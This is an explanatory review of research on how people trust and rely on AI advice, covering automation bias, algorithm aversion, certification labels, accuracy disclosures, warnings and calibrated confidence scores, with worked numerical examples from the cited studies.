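In one study, 300 participants each saw 30 pictures, along with an AI's identification of each picture. Half the participants saw animals and half saw shapes. Some pictures were familiar, such as a dog or a triangle. The rest were obscure animals, such as the markhor, or shapes the researchers had invented and given names like "Scleratice". Participants said whether they thought each identification was accurate, and received no feedback. They judged correctly over 99% of the time for familiar shapes and 90% for familiar animals, but only about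 half the time for unfamiliar pictures.

Participants were more likely to accept the AI's answer for an unfamiliar picture if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. The article gives odds ratios of 1.62 for shapes and 1.56 for animals, although the coefficient printed for animals implies about 1.78. An odds ratio of 1.62 means that someone who accepted half of the AI's answers after seeing it get a familiar picture wrong would accept about 62% after seeing it get one right.

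Whether this habit is sensible depends on how closely the AI's accuracy on familiar pictures is linked to its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In this experiment, the AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. If those rates applied equally to familiar and unfamiliar pictures, the AI's answer on a familiar picture helped indicate which phase it was in. By a rough calculation, its next answer would be right 73% of the time after a visible success and 40% after a visible mistake.

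Someone who accepted every AI answer after a success and rejected every one after a mistake would have judged about 68% of the unfamiliar pictures correctly. Participants reacted in the right direction but gained almost nothing from it, judging only about 50% correctly.

Outside the laboratory the link may be weak or absent. An AI that recognises dogs may still fail on rare animals, because it probably had fewer examples of them to learn from. A user who checks it on dogs and then trusts it on markhors assumes that the two tasks are equally hard for the AI. She could also make the opposite mistake and distrust a system because it fails at something she finds easy, such as simple arithmetic, when it is excellent at a specialised task that she cannot judge.

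In the same experiment, trust followed accuracy slowly. When the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 out of 7 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. When accuracy returned to 80%, trust recovered only partly unless participants also received a suitable message.

The most effective message told participants about an update to the AI's underlying model. It left trust about 0.7 points higher than no message did, and higher than before the errors. An apology helped less, and denying responsibility was least effective. All groups saw equally accurate answers in the last phase, so the additional trust came entirely from the message. Such a message could mislead people if nobody had checked that the update worked, but an honest one would be a good reason to discount the AI's old record.

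### Too much reliance after success, too little after failure

Research on automation has found that people rely too much on systems that are nearly always right, and that they abandon good systems after seeing them fail. These findings seem to conflict.

A long run of success can make people stop checking. Suppose a user checks every recommendation from a system that is right 80% of the time, and her checks catch three-quarters of its errors. Out of 100 recommendations, 20 are wrong and she follows 5 of those. She then gets a system that is right 95% of the time. Checking now seems hardly worthwhile, so she checks only one recommendation in five. Out of 100 recommendations, 5 are wrong and she follows about 4 of those.

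Her decisions have improved slightly, but she now follows 85% of the wrong advice she receives, up from 25%. By the usual measure, the better system has made her much more prone to automation bias. Whether she relies on it too much depends on how much time and effort the checks take and how serious the remaining errors are. If a check takes a minute and an error could kill a patient, she should have kept checking.

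A nearly perfect record also teaches people little about where a system fails. A person may learn from 20 errors that the system struggles with blurred pictures, but can only guess at its weaknesses from one. Two findings fit this account. In the third experiment by Yin and colleagues, participants who had seen a perfect score followed later advice more readily. In an older study of automated engine monitoring, cited by Freel and colleagues, people kept relying on the system after a simulated catastrophic failure.

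In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published the best-known evidence for the opposite reaction. According to Yin and colleagues' summary, people stopped trusting an algorithm after they saw it make a mistake, even when it predicted better than humans did. A person who reacts this way will probably soon abandon a good system, because a system that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten recommendations. If the person's own accuracy is 80%, abandoning the system doubles their error rate.

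Whether users abandon a system or rely on it too much depends partly on what they can see. Errors can only turn users against a system if they notice them, so users are most likely to abandon it when outcomes are visible and they believe they could do the job themselves. They are most likely to rely on it too much when errors are rare or hard to recognise and checking takes effort. A claim of high accuracy, or perhaps a certificate, could encourage either reaction by making people less watchful before the first error and more disappointed after it.

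The effect of errors also depends on the kind of choice people have. Someone who must either adopt or reject an algorithm can respond to a bad forecast only by giving up all the good ones too. In a later experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to rely on an algorithm when they could slightly adjust its predictions. In the speed-dating experiments, participants could accept some predictions and reject others, and a poor record lowered their switching rate but didn't end their reliance.

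People do not always rely too much or too little on AI advice. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), over 400 people played a game in which they drilled for oil on a map. An AI adviser of low, medium or high accuracy suggested where to drill. Players made 25 choices on each of three maps and learned the yield of each spot as soon as they drilled there. Their reliance broadly matched the adviser's accuracy, with no sign of automation bias or algorithm aversion.

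The players had no expertise to defend, the stakes were low, and they could see the result of every choice. Few people who take advice on a diagnosis or a loan learn the outcome so quickly, and many never learn it at all. Even in the game, the adviser's accuracy affected players' choices more than it affected how willing they said they were to accept the adviser.

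## Certification labels and audits

Certification labels are meant for people who cannot read test evidence themselves. An auditor compares an AI system, or the company behind it, with a list of criteria and awards a label if it meets them. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, call the certifying organisation a "trust surrogate", because users can trust the organisation instead of judging the AI.

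A label should change a user's opinion of a system only if she trusts the organisation that issued it and the audit covered something that matters to her. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a proposal for certifying machine-learning applications, notes that most certification depends heavily on trust in the auditors' competence and judgement.

Suppose a user thinks that half the available systems are accurate enough for her task, and that an honest audit of accuracy would pass 90% of those systems and 20% of the rest. If she sees a label saying that a system passed, the chance that it is accurate enough rises from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If she thinks the issuer is as likely to sell the label to anyone who pays as to audit honestly, the chance rises only to 61%. If the audit covered only data protection, and this is unrelated to accuracy, the chance stays at 50% even if the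 auditor is honest.

### What the audit covered

For their study, Scharowski and colleagues used a real label, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. Companies apply for it voluntarily. Outside auditors check the product against 35 criteria, an independent committee reviews their report, and the company must fix any problems before it receives the label. The label is valid for three years, with two audits in that time.

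Twelve of the criteria concern security, eight data protection, nine reliability and six the fair treatment of users. For reliability, Scharowski and colleagues give the example of keeping the service running, which is different from being accurate. A medical AI could stay online and still get many diagnoses wrong. After interviewing 12 people, the researchers concluded that labels can ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about how well a model performs are harder to address.

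Other audits cover less. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), researchers assessed software that recognises emotions in faces, using a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. They examined only reliability and fairness, partly because they were more interested in the certification process than in complete coverage. At first, they did not have enough data to check whether the software was fair to different demographic groups. They then improved the system and reassessed it against the same criteria. The audit was useful to the developers, but users would not be able to tell from the word "certified" on the finished product that nobody had assessed its privacy.

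Some certificates assess a company's working methods more than its product. Fresz, summarising two studies of practitioners, expects AI certification to rely mainly on analysing the processes used to create a system. According to the Responsible AI Institute's *Global Group of Experts Advises on Concrete Steps*, certifying anything beyond an organisation's system for managing AI will require further work. Well-run companies may make more accurate products on average, but someone deciding whether to follow one recommendation needs more specific information.

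### Conflicting results on trust

Researchers disagree about whether labels raise trust in AI. Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people, matched to the Swiss census, and found that labels do raise trust. The effect was larger when AI was used for medical diagnosis, loan approval and hiring than for music recommendations, route planning and price comparison.

Labels also raised trust in three experiments reported in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). The researchers distinguished cognitive trust, based on a judgement of the system's competence and reliability, from affective trust, based on an emotional bond. A simple label raised both, but people became more willing to use the system mainly because of cognitive trust. Labels had a stronger effect when they listed principles of trustworthy AI.

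Two other studies found little or no effect. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not change trust in AI systems, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine inheriting money and decide how much of it an adviser should invest for them. One group had an automated adviser with no further information, a second had one that a reliable agency had certified for unbiased processes, and a third had one with a mathematical proof that it took clients' preferences into account. A comparison group had a certified human adviser.

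| Study | Label | What participants reported | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | Digital Trust Label | Trust, willingness to use | Higher, especially when stakes were high |
| de Almeida and colleagues | Simple label, or one listing principles | Trust, intention to use | Higher |
| Wischnewski and colleagues | Several kinds of trust seal | Trust | Generally none |
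| Tausch and colleagues | Certificate or mathematical proof | Trust, size of an imaginary investment | Almost none |

None of the four studies measured reliance on advice. The imaginary investment comes closest, but participants could not lose any money.

Part of the disagreement may come from how easily participants could guess what the researchers expected. Scharowski and colleagues had the same people judge AI with and without the label, which made the label hard to overlook. That cannot explain the results of de Almeida and colleagues, who showed a label to only some participants in their first experiment. But they recruited those participants through social media and direct messages, so some may have known the researchers and wanted to help. Tausch and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and showed each participant only one kind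 of adviser.

The samples also differed in size. The first experiment by de Almeida and colleagues had 128 participants, who were 28 years old on average and mostly lived in Germany. If half of them saw the label, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation between the groups. Experiments of this size often miss smaller effects and tend to overestimate the ones they find. The experiment by Tausch and colleagues had about 130 people in each group, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations. It could have missed a small effect, but probably not one of half a standard deviation.

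What the label certified probably also mattered. Someone choosing an investment adviser mainly wants to know whether it will make money, and a certificate that its processes are unbiased is weak evidence of that.

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a system has some property for every possible input, so it might seem more convincing than tests, which cover a limited number of cases. It could establish, for example, that an adviser always recommends a low-risk portfolio to a client who wants to avoid risk, but the portfolio could still lose money. Participants who gave the proof little weight may have understood its limits, or may not have understood the proof at all. In the study by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants wanted verification seals more than any other kind, although they understood them least.

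Tausch and colleagues report a higher median investment with the verified adviser, 65,000 euros compared with 50,000, but only as a descriptive difference. Their abstract also gives the sum available as 10,000 euros, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Participants responded much more strongly to learning whether an investment had succeeded or failed than to the verification. The result of one investment is weak evidence about an adviser, since good advisers sometimes lose money, but participants could understand it.

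According to Tausch and colleagues, Wischnewski's group explained the result of their earlier study by a *trust tipping point*, meaning that a label helps a system that people distrust but adds nothing once their trust has passed a certain level. This could explain why the Swiss label had a larger effect when the stakes were high, if people start with more doubts about a diagnosis than about a playlist. However, de Almeida and colleagues found that labels worked in both high-stakes and low-stakes settings.

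The tipping point also seems to conflict with the barrier that Horowitz and Kahn proposed, in which evidence about testing matters only to people who already trust AI enough. Sceptics should respond most to a label if the tipping point is right, and least if the barrier is right. Both could be true if labels worked only on people who neither reject AI nor already trust the system. But a theory with two adjustable thresholds could explain almost any result, so for a test to be useful, researchers would have to specify in advance where the label's effect should begin and end.

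A simpler possible explanation is that a seal works only for people who trust its issuer. Its average effect would then depend on the share of such people in the sample. For example, if a seal raises trust by 0.4 points among people who trust the issuer and does nothing for anyone else, its average effect will be 0.32 points when 80% of participants trust the issuer and 0.08 points when 20% do. Two well-run studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about seals in general. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because people who trust certifiers may also be more trusting in other ways.

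### Systems without a label

Labels can also change how people see unlabelled systems. In the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, participants who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less and were less willing to use it.

Whether that reaction is fair depends on how many systems have been audited. Suppose half of the 100 systems on the market are good, and the audit again passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If auditors examine all 100, 45 good and 10 bad systems get the label. Only 5 of the 45 unlabelled systems (11%) are good, so users have good reason to avoid them. If auditors have examined only 10 typical systems, about 48% of the unlabelled systems are good, so a missing label is very weak evidence that a system is bad.

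*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) argues that pass-or-fail labels are ambiguous when certification is voluntary. An unlabelled product may have failed the audit, or its maker may never have applied. A label with several levels partly avoids this problem, because a product that meets only the minimum standard still gets the lowest-level label.

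Pfeuffer tested a trustworthiness label on 100 people, using invented brands of smart fridges and voice assistants. The label resembled a traffic light and showed whether a product's trustworthiness was low, intermediate or high. When the label showed a higher level, participants trusted the product more, were more willing to use it and thought it was worth more money, but their opinion of the brand did not change.

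Participants in Pfeuffer's study rated unlabelled products about the same as products with an intermediate label. This rating is reasonable if unlabelled products are typical, but too generous if makers of poor products avoid the audit. The results do not contradict those of de Almeida and colleagues, because an unlabelled product can rank in the middle and still lose some trust when a certified competitor appears beside it.

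### Certificates before and after use

An online experiment with 644 participants measured reliance and tested whether a certificate makes people less watchful at first and more disappointed by errors later. The consulting company OwnYourAI reports the main results in *Certified But Imperfect*, its summary of the research article of the same title. The summary is weaker evidence than the article, particularly on the details of how reliance changed.

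Participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The system was certified for some participants and uncertified for others, and it was either reliable or unreliable. Before using it, participants rated their trust at 3.53 on average if the system was certified and 3.19 if it was not. Their vigilance, or readiness to watch for mistakes, was 3.67 with a certificate and 3.87 without.

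A user can sensibly check AI advice less if she has good reason to expect fewer errors. A certificate that covers only data protection doesn't give her that reason, but she may still check less because of it. The same is true if she relies on the certificate for a task that the auditors never examined.

After participants had used the system, its reliability influenced their trust and vigilance most strongly, and the certificate no longer directly affected either. This is encouraging for tasks in which users can see how well a system performs. But many users cannot tell good advice from bad, and for them the initial drop in vigilance might last much longer.

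An unreliable system disappointed participants more if it was certified, because it fell further short of their expectations, and this disappointment reduced their trust. The certified system did not necessarily end up less trusted than the uncertified one, because trust in it had started higher. For example, if poor performance had lowered trust in both systems to 2.5, trust would have fallen by 1.03 points for the certified system and 0.69 for the uncertified one.

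The results for reliance are harder to interpret. According to OwnYourAI, certification helped participants make more appropriate decisions, especially with the unreliable system, because they followed its correct advice more often. The study measured relative AI reliance, which leaves out cases where the AI was wrong. A certificate could raise this measure by helping people recognise good advice or by making them follow all advice more often.

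Suppose a user disagrees with an unreliable system 100 times on questions with two possible answers, and the system is right in 40 of those cases. Without a certificate, she switches to the system's answer 30% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She corrects 12 wrong answers and abandons 18 right ones, a net loss of 6 correct answers. With a certificate, she switches 40% of the time, correcting 16 answers and abandoning 24, a net loss of 8. The certificate raises her relative AI reliance from 30% to 40% but makes her decisions worse.

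Ruling this out would also require knowing how often participants kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. If they did so as often with the certificate as without it, the certificate improved their decisions. The only improvement the summary reports is in how often they followed correct advice.

Participants followed more of the correct advice from a system even though it had disappointed them. Trust and reliance often diverge, and participants may have kept giving a certified system another chance even as their opinion of it fell. They may also have blamed its mistakes on difficult cases. Asking them after each decision why they accepted or rejected the advice would help distinguish these explanations.

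### Which certifiers people accept

A companion study asked 15 AI experts and 15 lay users what they thought of certification. According to OwnYourAI's summary, *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, lay users saw certificates as a clear reason to trust a system. The experts were more sceptical and wanted to know how rigorous the certification process was. Both groups preferred independent organisations as certifiers, though they thought well of government agencies too. Only one lay user supported certification by private companies, which interviewees suspected of conflicts of interest.

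People interviewed by Scharowski and colleagues also strongly preferred independent audits. However, Scharowski and colleagues note that outside auditors may not get access to a company's internal processes, which are often trade secrets. Internal auditors can see more, but companies usually do not publish the findings, and outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone acted on the recommendations.

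Even an independent certifier may struggle to win people's trust. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* describes 16 interviews with developers, users and other people interested in AI. Half of the interviewees doubted that an issuer would be objective and feared bribery or manipulation, as had happened with other seals. Nobody could name an obvious authority to issue the label. If seals work mainly for people who trust the issuer, a new certifier may have to build a reputation before its seal has much effect.

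Some interviewees also misread the label itself, a prototype modelled on the European Union's energy label. It covered a model's energy efficiency, robustness and accuracy. Most interviewees considered accuracy and performance essential, but some misunderstood the term "robustness", the weights given to different measures, or the overall score. An efficient model could get a good overall score despite mediocre accuracy, and a user who took the score as a measure of accuracy would rely on the model too much.

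Certificates also go out of date. In the companion interviews, experts wanted certifiers to recheck a system after every update, while lay users preferred annual checks. The experts' proposal suits AI better, because an update could make a system less accurate the day after its annual check, but it would cost more for systems that change often. Experts suggested preventing fraud with technical protections such as cryptographic labels, while lay users put more emphasis on strict laws and penalties.

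A certificate can affect which systems people use even if it has no effect on their trust. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification but acknowledges that certificates may not change behaviour if buyers do not care enough about them. It predicts that certificates will matter when organisations make them part of decisions about purchasing, regulation and investment. For example, a hospital could buy only certified diagnostic systems, and its doctors would then use one whatever they thought of the label. They would still have to decide which of the system's recommendations to follow.

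Experts in the companion study therefore wanted certifiers to assess how well doctors and an AI system perform together, not just the system alone. The two results can differ considerably. The pathologists Rosbach and colleagues studied made smaller errors on average with the AI's help, but at the threshold for DNA sequencing they changed more assessments from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An audit of the AI's accuracy alone would not have detected this.

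## How to tell users about test results, limits and uncertainty

Whoever tests a system must then decide what to show its users. Besides a label, they could show a single accuracy figure, a description of where the system fails, a general warning, or a score beside each recommendation. In the experiments so far, people made better use of information about each case than of information about the system as a whole, but information about a case also misled them when it was wrong.

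### One figure for the whole system

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 American adults to predict whether particular people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants saw facts such as each person's age, education and weekly working hours. They made ten practice predictions and 40 paid ones, and found out after each whether they were right. Some worked alone, and the rest saw recommendations from a model that was right in 80% of cases. One group read beforehand that "The AI teammate's suggestion is correct 80% of the time".

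| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% |
| Recommendation and overall accuracy, with an explanation | 79.6% |
| Recommendation and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Recommendation, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The group that knew the model's overall accuracy agreed with it more often than the group that saw only its recommendations, but scored just 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

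Participants had little to gain from the overall accuracy figure in this task. People working alone were right 78% of the time, so someone who believed the figure and followed every recommendation would have gained only two percentage points. Participants also saw the outcomes of 50 predictions, so those without the figure could work out roughly how accurate the model was. An overall figure should help more when the system is much better than its users and they get no feedback.

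### Accuracy on similar cases

Behzad and colleagues produced the figure for similar people by training a second, simpler model to predict when the main model would be wrong. The second model was a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups based on the answers to a series of questions. They then counted how often the main model had been right in each group. A participant might read that the model was 80% accurate overall and 82.5% accurate for people similar to the one in the case. For the aircraft system, the equivalent would be its accuracy in cloud.

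Participants who saw this figure or a confidence score did better than the model alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. But the evidence that either format beats an overall figure is weak. The confidence-score group was only 2.9 points ahead of the group that saw the overall figure, and the gaps between groups have a standard error of about 1.7 points. The groups differed most clearly from the people who worked alone, but the researchers recruited those people separately, so they may also have differed in other ways.

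The researchers also deliberately included misleading figures. For half of the model's wrong predictions, the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people were both above 80%, and for the other half both were below. Participants who saw either figure were less likely to follow a wrong prediction when the figure was low, and more likely when it was high, than those who saw only the recommendation. The researchers detected no difference between the two formats in these effects.

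Testers can produce an accuracy figure for similar cases by counting successes and failures, without access to the model's internal calculations, which is a practical advantage over a confidence score. They should count new cases, because the main model in this experiment was right on 90% of the cases in its training data but only 80% of new ones, so figures based on the training data would have been too high.

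### Showing people a limitation

Admitting an AI system's weakness did not put people off in an experiment on skin cancer, though developers might worry that it would. For *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) recruited 418 people in the United Kingdom to judge an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score showing how closely the image resembled the system's training data, and a map of the parts of the image that had most influenced the result.

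The five groups received different introductions. One group saw no examples, another saw examples of confident assessments, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The last group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the assessment, even though the lesion was the same.

People who learned about this weakness trusted the assessments slightly more than people who saw no examples (about 73 versus 67 on a scale of 0 to 100) and gave higher estimates of the system's accuracy (about 75 versus 69). The candour may have impressed them, or they may have responded to getting more information. The best way to separate these explanations is to compare them with the group that saw the same kinds of example but did not learn about the weakness. Those two groups differed by only two or three points, which could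 be chance. So the experiment gives no sign that disclosing a limitation lowers trust, but it does not establish that disclosure raises it.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the set of lesions people saw mattered much more than the introduction. This conclusion comes partly from how they measured calibration, as the distance between a participant's rating of the system and its actual performance on that participant's 15 lesions. Suppose the system were right on 60% of one set and 90% of another, and everyone rated it 70%. The distances would be 10 and 20 points, so the set of lesions would explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed a difference between the sets. In the raw trust ratings, the set of lesions explained 6.4% of the variation, and adding the introduction explained another 5.4%.

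Participants' ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 lesions, which is unsurprising because only the researchers knew which assessments were correct. Participants also made no diagnoses of their own, so the experiment does not show whether knowing about the weakness would have helped anyone reject a bad assessment. The information would be difficult to apply in any case, because a user who knows that brightness can affect the result still doesn't know whether it has affected this one.

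### General warnings

A warning such as "AI can make mistakes, so check its answers" contains even less information about the case at hand. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested a more elaborate version on 131 people in four small experiments. Participants sorted either geometric shapes into two types or pictures into real and computer-generated ones. They classified 216 items alone, then did so again in a second session with advice they believed came from an AI.

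All participants learned that the system had done very well in a validation test but could still make errors. One group also read that some errors might be obvious to humans, that human intuition was a useful guide to the others, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

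| | With the warning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Correct final answers, calculated from these rates | 79.2% | 79.4% |

According to the abstract, the warning worsened performance, but these figures better fit the article's discussion, which reports no overall change and a slight tendency towards worse results. Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit. In the more detailed analysis, people with the warning benefited less from correct advice, and there was only weak evidence that incorrect advice harmed them less.

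A warning can do more harm than good if it makes people equally sceptical of right and wrong advice. Suppose a user disagrees with a system on 100 questions with two possible answers, and the system is right on 70 of them. If she switches to the system's answer 60% of the time, she corrects 42 wrong answers and gives up 18 right ones, a net gain of 24. If a warning lowers her switching rate to 50% for both right and wrong advice, she corrects 35 and gives up 15, a net gain of 20. She follows wrong advice less often, but her decisions are worse overall. Such a warning improves decisions only if the system is wrong in most disagreements, in which case it should probably not be giving advice.

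The warning in this experiment could not have helped people identify which advice to doubt, because the researchers placed the errors at random. Participants could recognise errors only from their own knowledge of the shapes or pictures. A warning about a real weakness, such as poor performance in cloudy conditions, could at least help users focus on the cases where errors are more likely.

The timing of a disclaimer may also matter. Peters and Scharlau cite one study in which a disclaimer shown before a conversation with a chatbot did not change people's attitudes to its answers, and another in which disclaimers reduced over-reliance. In the second study, the disclaimer stayed on the screen throughout, which Peters and Scharlau suggest may be more effective. The two studies used different tasks and disclaimers, so permanent warnings are worth testing but not yet shown to work better. Such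 a test should also measure how often people reject good advice.

### Choosing between systems of hidden quality

People may have to choose an AI system before they take its advice, and a developer with a bad product has a strong incentive to publish only its best results. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market like this for AI systems with 330 participants, who faced 30 decisions about loan applications, hotel reviews and pictures of skin lesions. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems without first seeing that system's answer.

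Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers gave every good system and a third of the bad ones an accuracy figure of about 90%, and gave the other bad systems about 65%. The bad systems with high figures represented products that do well in a published test but fail on other data. Participants knew that some bad systems had high figures. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw the accuracy figures. A smaller group of 30 saw the figures and whether each system's training data was good, which identified the good systems with certainty.

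The table shows how useful the accuracy figures were. The second and third columns are calculated from the experiment's settings, and the fourth combines participants who saw accuracy figures with those who saw nothing.

| Bad systems in every ten | Chance that a system with a high figure is good | Its expected accuracy | Decisions handed to an AI | Extra correct answers per ten from seeing the figures |
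|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Participants used the accuracy figures to avoid bad systems, but the figures had no detectable effect on how often they used any AI. Erlei and colleagues designed the experiment expecting people to be right about 55% of the time without help. If that estimate was roughly correct, participants who had the figures should have handed nearly every decision to an AI when three in ten systems were bad, and none when nine in ten were.

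Even people who could identify a good system with certainty handed only 57.7% of decisions to AI. They could have earned about a fifth more by always choosing a good system. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust as possible reasons. The result comes only from the market where nine in ten systems were bad, which may have made people wary of AI in general. Full information might have had more effect in a better market.

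Accuracy figures are enough to rank AI systems if the tests are comparable. To decide whether to use a system at all, people also need to know how well they would do without it. These participants were given no direct comparison. They learned after every decision whether it was right, but they would have had to tally the results themselves.

### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score gives users a separate figure for each recommendation. Users can take these scores at face value only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the recommendations marked 80% are right, and likewise for other scores. Here, "calibrated" describes the system's scores, not a person's trust.

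Here is an invented test of 1,000 recommendations:

| Confidence score | Recommendations | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 390 | 78% |
| 70% | 300 | 204 | 68% |
| 50% | 200 | 106 | 53% |

The scores of 50% and 70% are about right, but those of 90% are 12 points too high. A common summary, the *expected calibration error*, averages the gaps between scores and actual accuracy, weighted by how often each score occurs. In this example, the error is (500 × 12 + 300 × 2 + 200 × 3) ÷ 1,000, or 7.2 percentage points.

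Confidence scores should be well calibrated, but to help users choose which recommendations to follow, they also have to be higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones. A system that is right 70% of the time and gives every recommendation a score of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help users tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, examined what happens when confidence scores are misleading. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered, saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI, and could then change their answer. Each suggestion came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, rather than a percentage. Ten of the 20 suggestions were right.

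Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with what the researchers call calibrated confidence and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated confidence. These gains appear in the abstract as "+20%" and "+2%", but they are differences in the share of correct answers. People in a pilot study solved about 26% of the puzzles unaided, so a gain of 20 points is much more than a 20% improvement.

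The two kinds of puzzle were more extreme than the words "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" suggest. In the eight calibrated puzzles, every right suggestion had high confidence and every wrong one had low confidence. In the seven miscalibrated puzzles, it was the other way round. A real system's well-calibrated scores are sometimes high for wrong answers, since one in five recommendations marked 80% should be wrong. The gap of 18 points is therefore probably much larger than a developer could expect from improving a real system's calibration.

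The design also allows a simpler reading of the results, that people were more likely to follow the AI's advice when its confidence was high. When a suggestion was wrong, "miscalibrated" and "high confidence" described the same puzzles, and the article gives the same figure for automation bias in both. If its figures are read as ordinary odds, participants who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong suggestion ended up wrong about 32% of the time when the AI's confidence was high and 12% when it was low. Those who started with a wrong answer and then saw a right suggestion failed to correct themselves about 35% of the time when its confidence was high and 86% when it was low.

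Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when confidence and correctness did not match, because they rated the calibrated suggestions as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But participants also rated high-confidence suggestions as more useful than low-confidence ones (2.48 against 1.87). If more of the calibrated suggestions had high confidence, that alone could explain the difference. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same confidence labels, so some of the effects may come from the puzzles themselves.

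The effect of a confidence score may depend on whether users can compare it with other scores. That may be why scores had no reliable effect on switching in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, where each participant saw only high scores or only lower ones. In the income and puzzle experiments, each participant saw both high and low scores from the same system, which made it easier to decide which recommendations to follow.

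Confidence scores can also make decisions worse. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, asked 135 people to identify objects in 192 distorted pictures. Each participant worked with one of three classifiers: one worse than people at the task, one about as good, and one better. Some participants saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw its confidence in each of the 16 possible answers as a shade of green.

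Showing people the classifier's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier but lowered them by 23% with the worst, where people also switched their answers more often. The worst classifier also had the worst-calibrated scores, which may have misled people, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of poor calibration from those of poor accuracy. The display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, so its effects may not come from confidence alone. Each group had only 20 to 24 people, and the analysis appears to treat each person's 192 answers as independent, which would make these results look more certain than they are.

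### Telling users that the scores are wrong

Developers could tell users when a system's confidence scores are too high or too low, and leave them to allow for it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants chose which of three cities a photograph showed, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

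In the first experiment, participants got no help in judging the scores.

| Average score | Noticed that scores were too low or too high | Adopted the AI's suggestion | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (about right) | Does not apply | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the average score was off by ten points in either direction, participants lost about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. Fewer than a third correctly judged whether the score was too low, about right or too high, which is worse than random guessing.

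In the second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither. During a practice phase, participants also learned whether each answer was right and, at the end, how well the AI had done overall. About three-quarters now recognised that the AI's confidence scores were too high or too low. Participants followed less wrong advice from the overconfident AI, but they also rejected more of its right advice. Their decisions were not significantly better overall than without this information and feedback.

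Participants seem to have taken inaccurate confidence scores as a sign of a bad system. A person who learns that an AI's scores are ten points too high should treat 80% as 70% and otherwise use the AI as before. If the scores are ten points too low, she should follow its advice more. But participants who had this help trusted the underconfident AI's predictions less than participants in the first experiment, who did not have it. The feedback on the AI's accuracy probably does not explain this, because the same help had no significant effect on trust in the AI whose scores were about right.

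This comparison is limited because Li and colleagues ran the experiments one after the other and did not randomly assign participants to receive help. They also provided the information and feedback together, so either could have caused the changes. Finally, they considered an AI well calibrated if its average confidence score matched its accuracy. An AI could meet this definition by being right on 50% of the answers it marked 90% and 90% of those it marked 50%, even though following its scores would be a mistake.

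Still, the results suggest that developers should correct the scores themselves rather than expect users to do it. In the invented test of 1,000 recommendations, they could replace every score of 90% with 78%, then check the new scores on cases they had not used for the correction. They would have to repeat the check when the system or its use changed, since scores that are right for clear photographs may be too high for cloudy ones.

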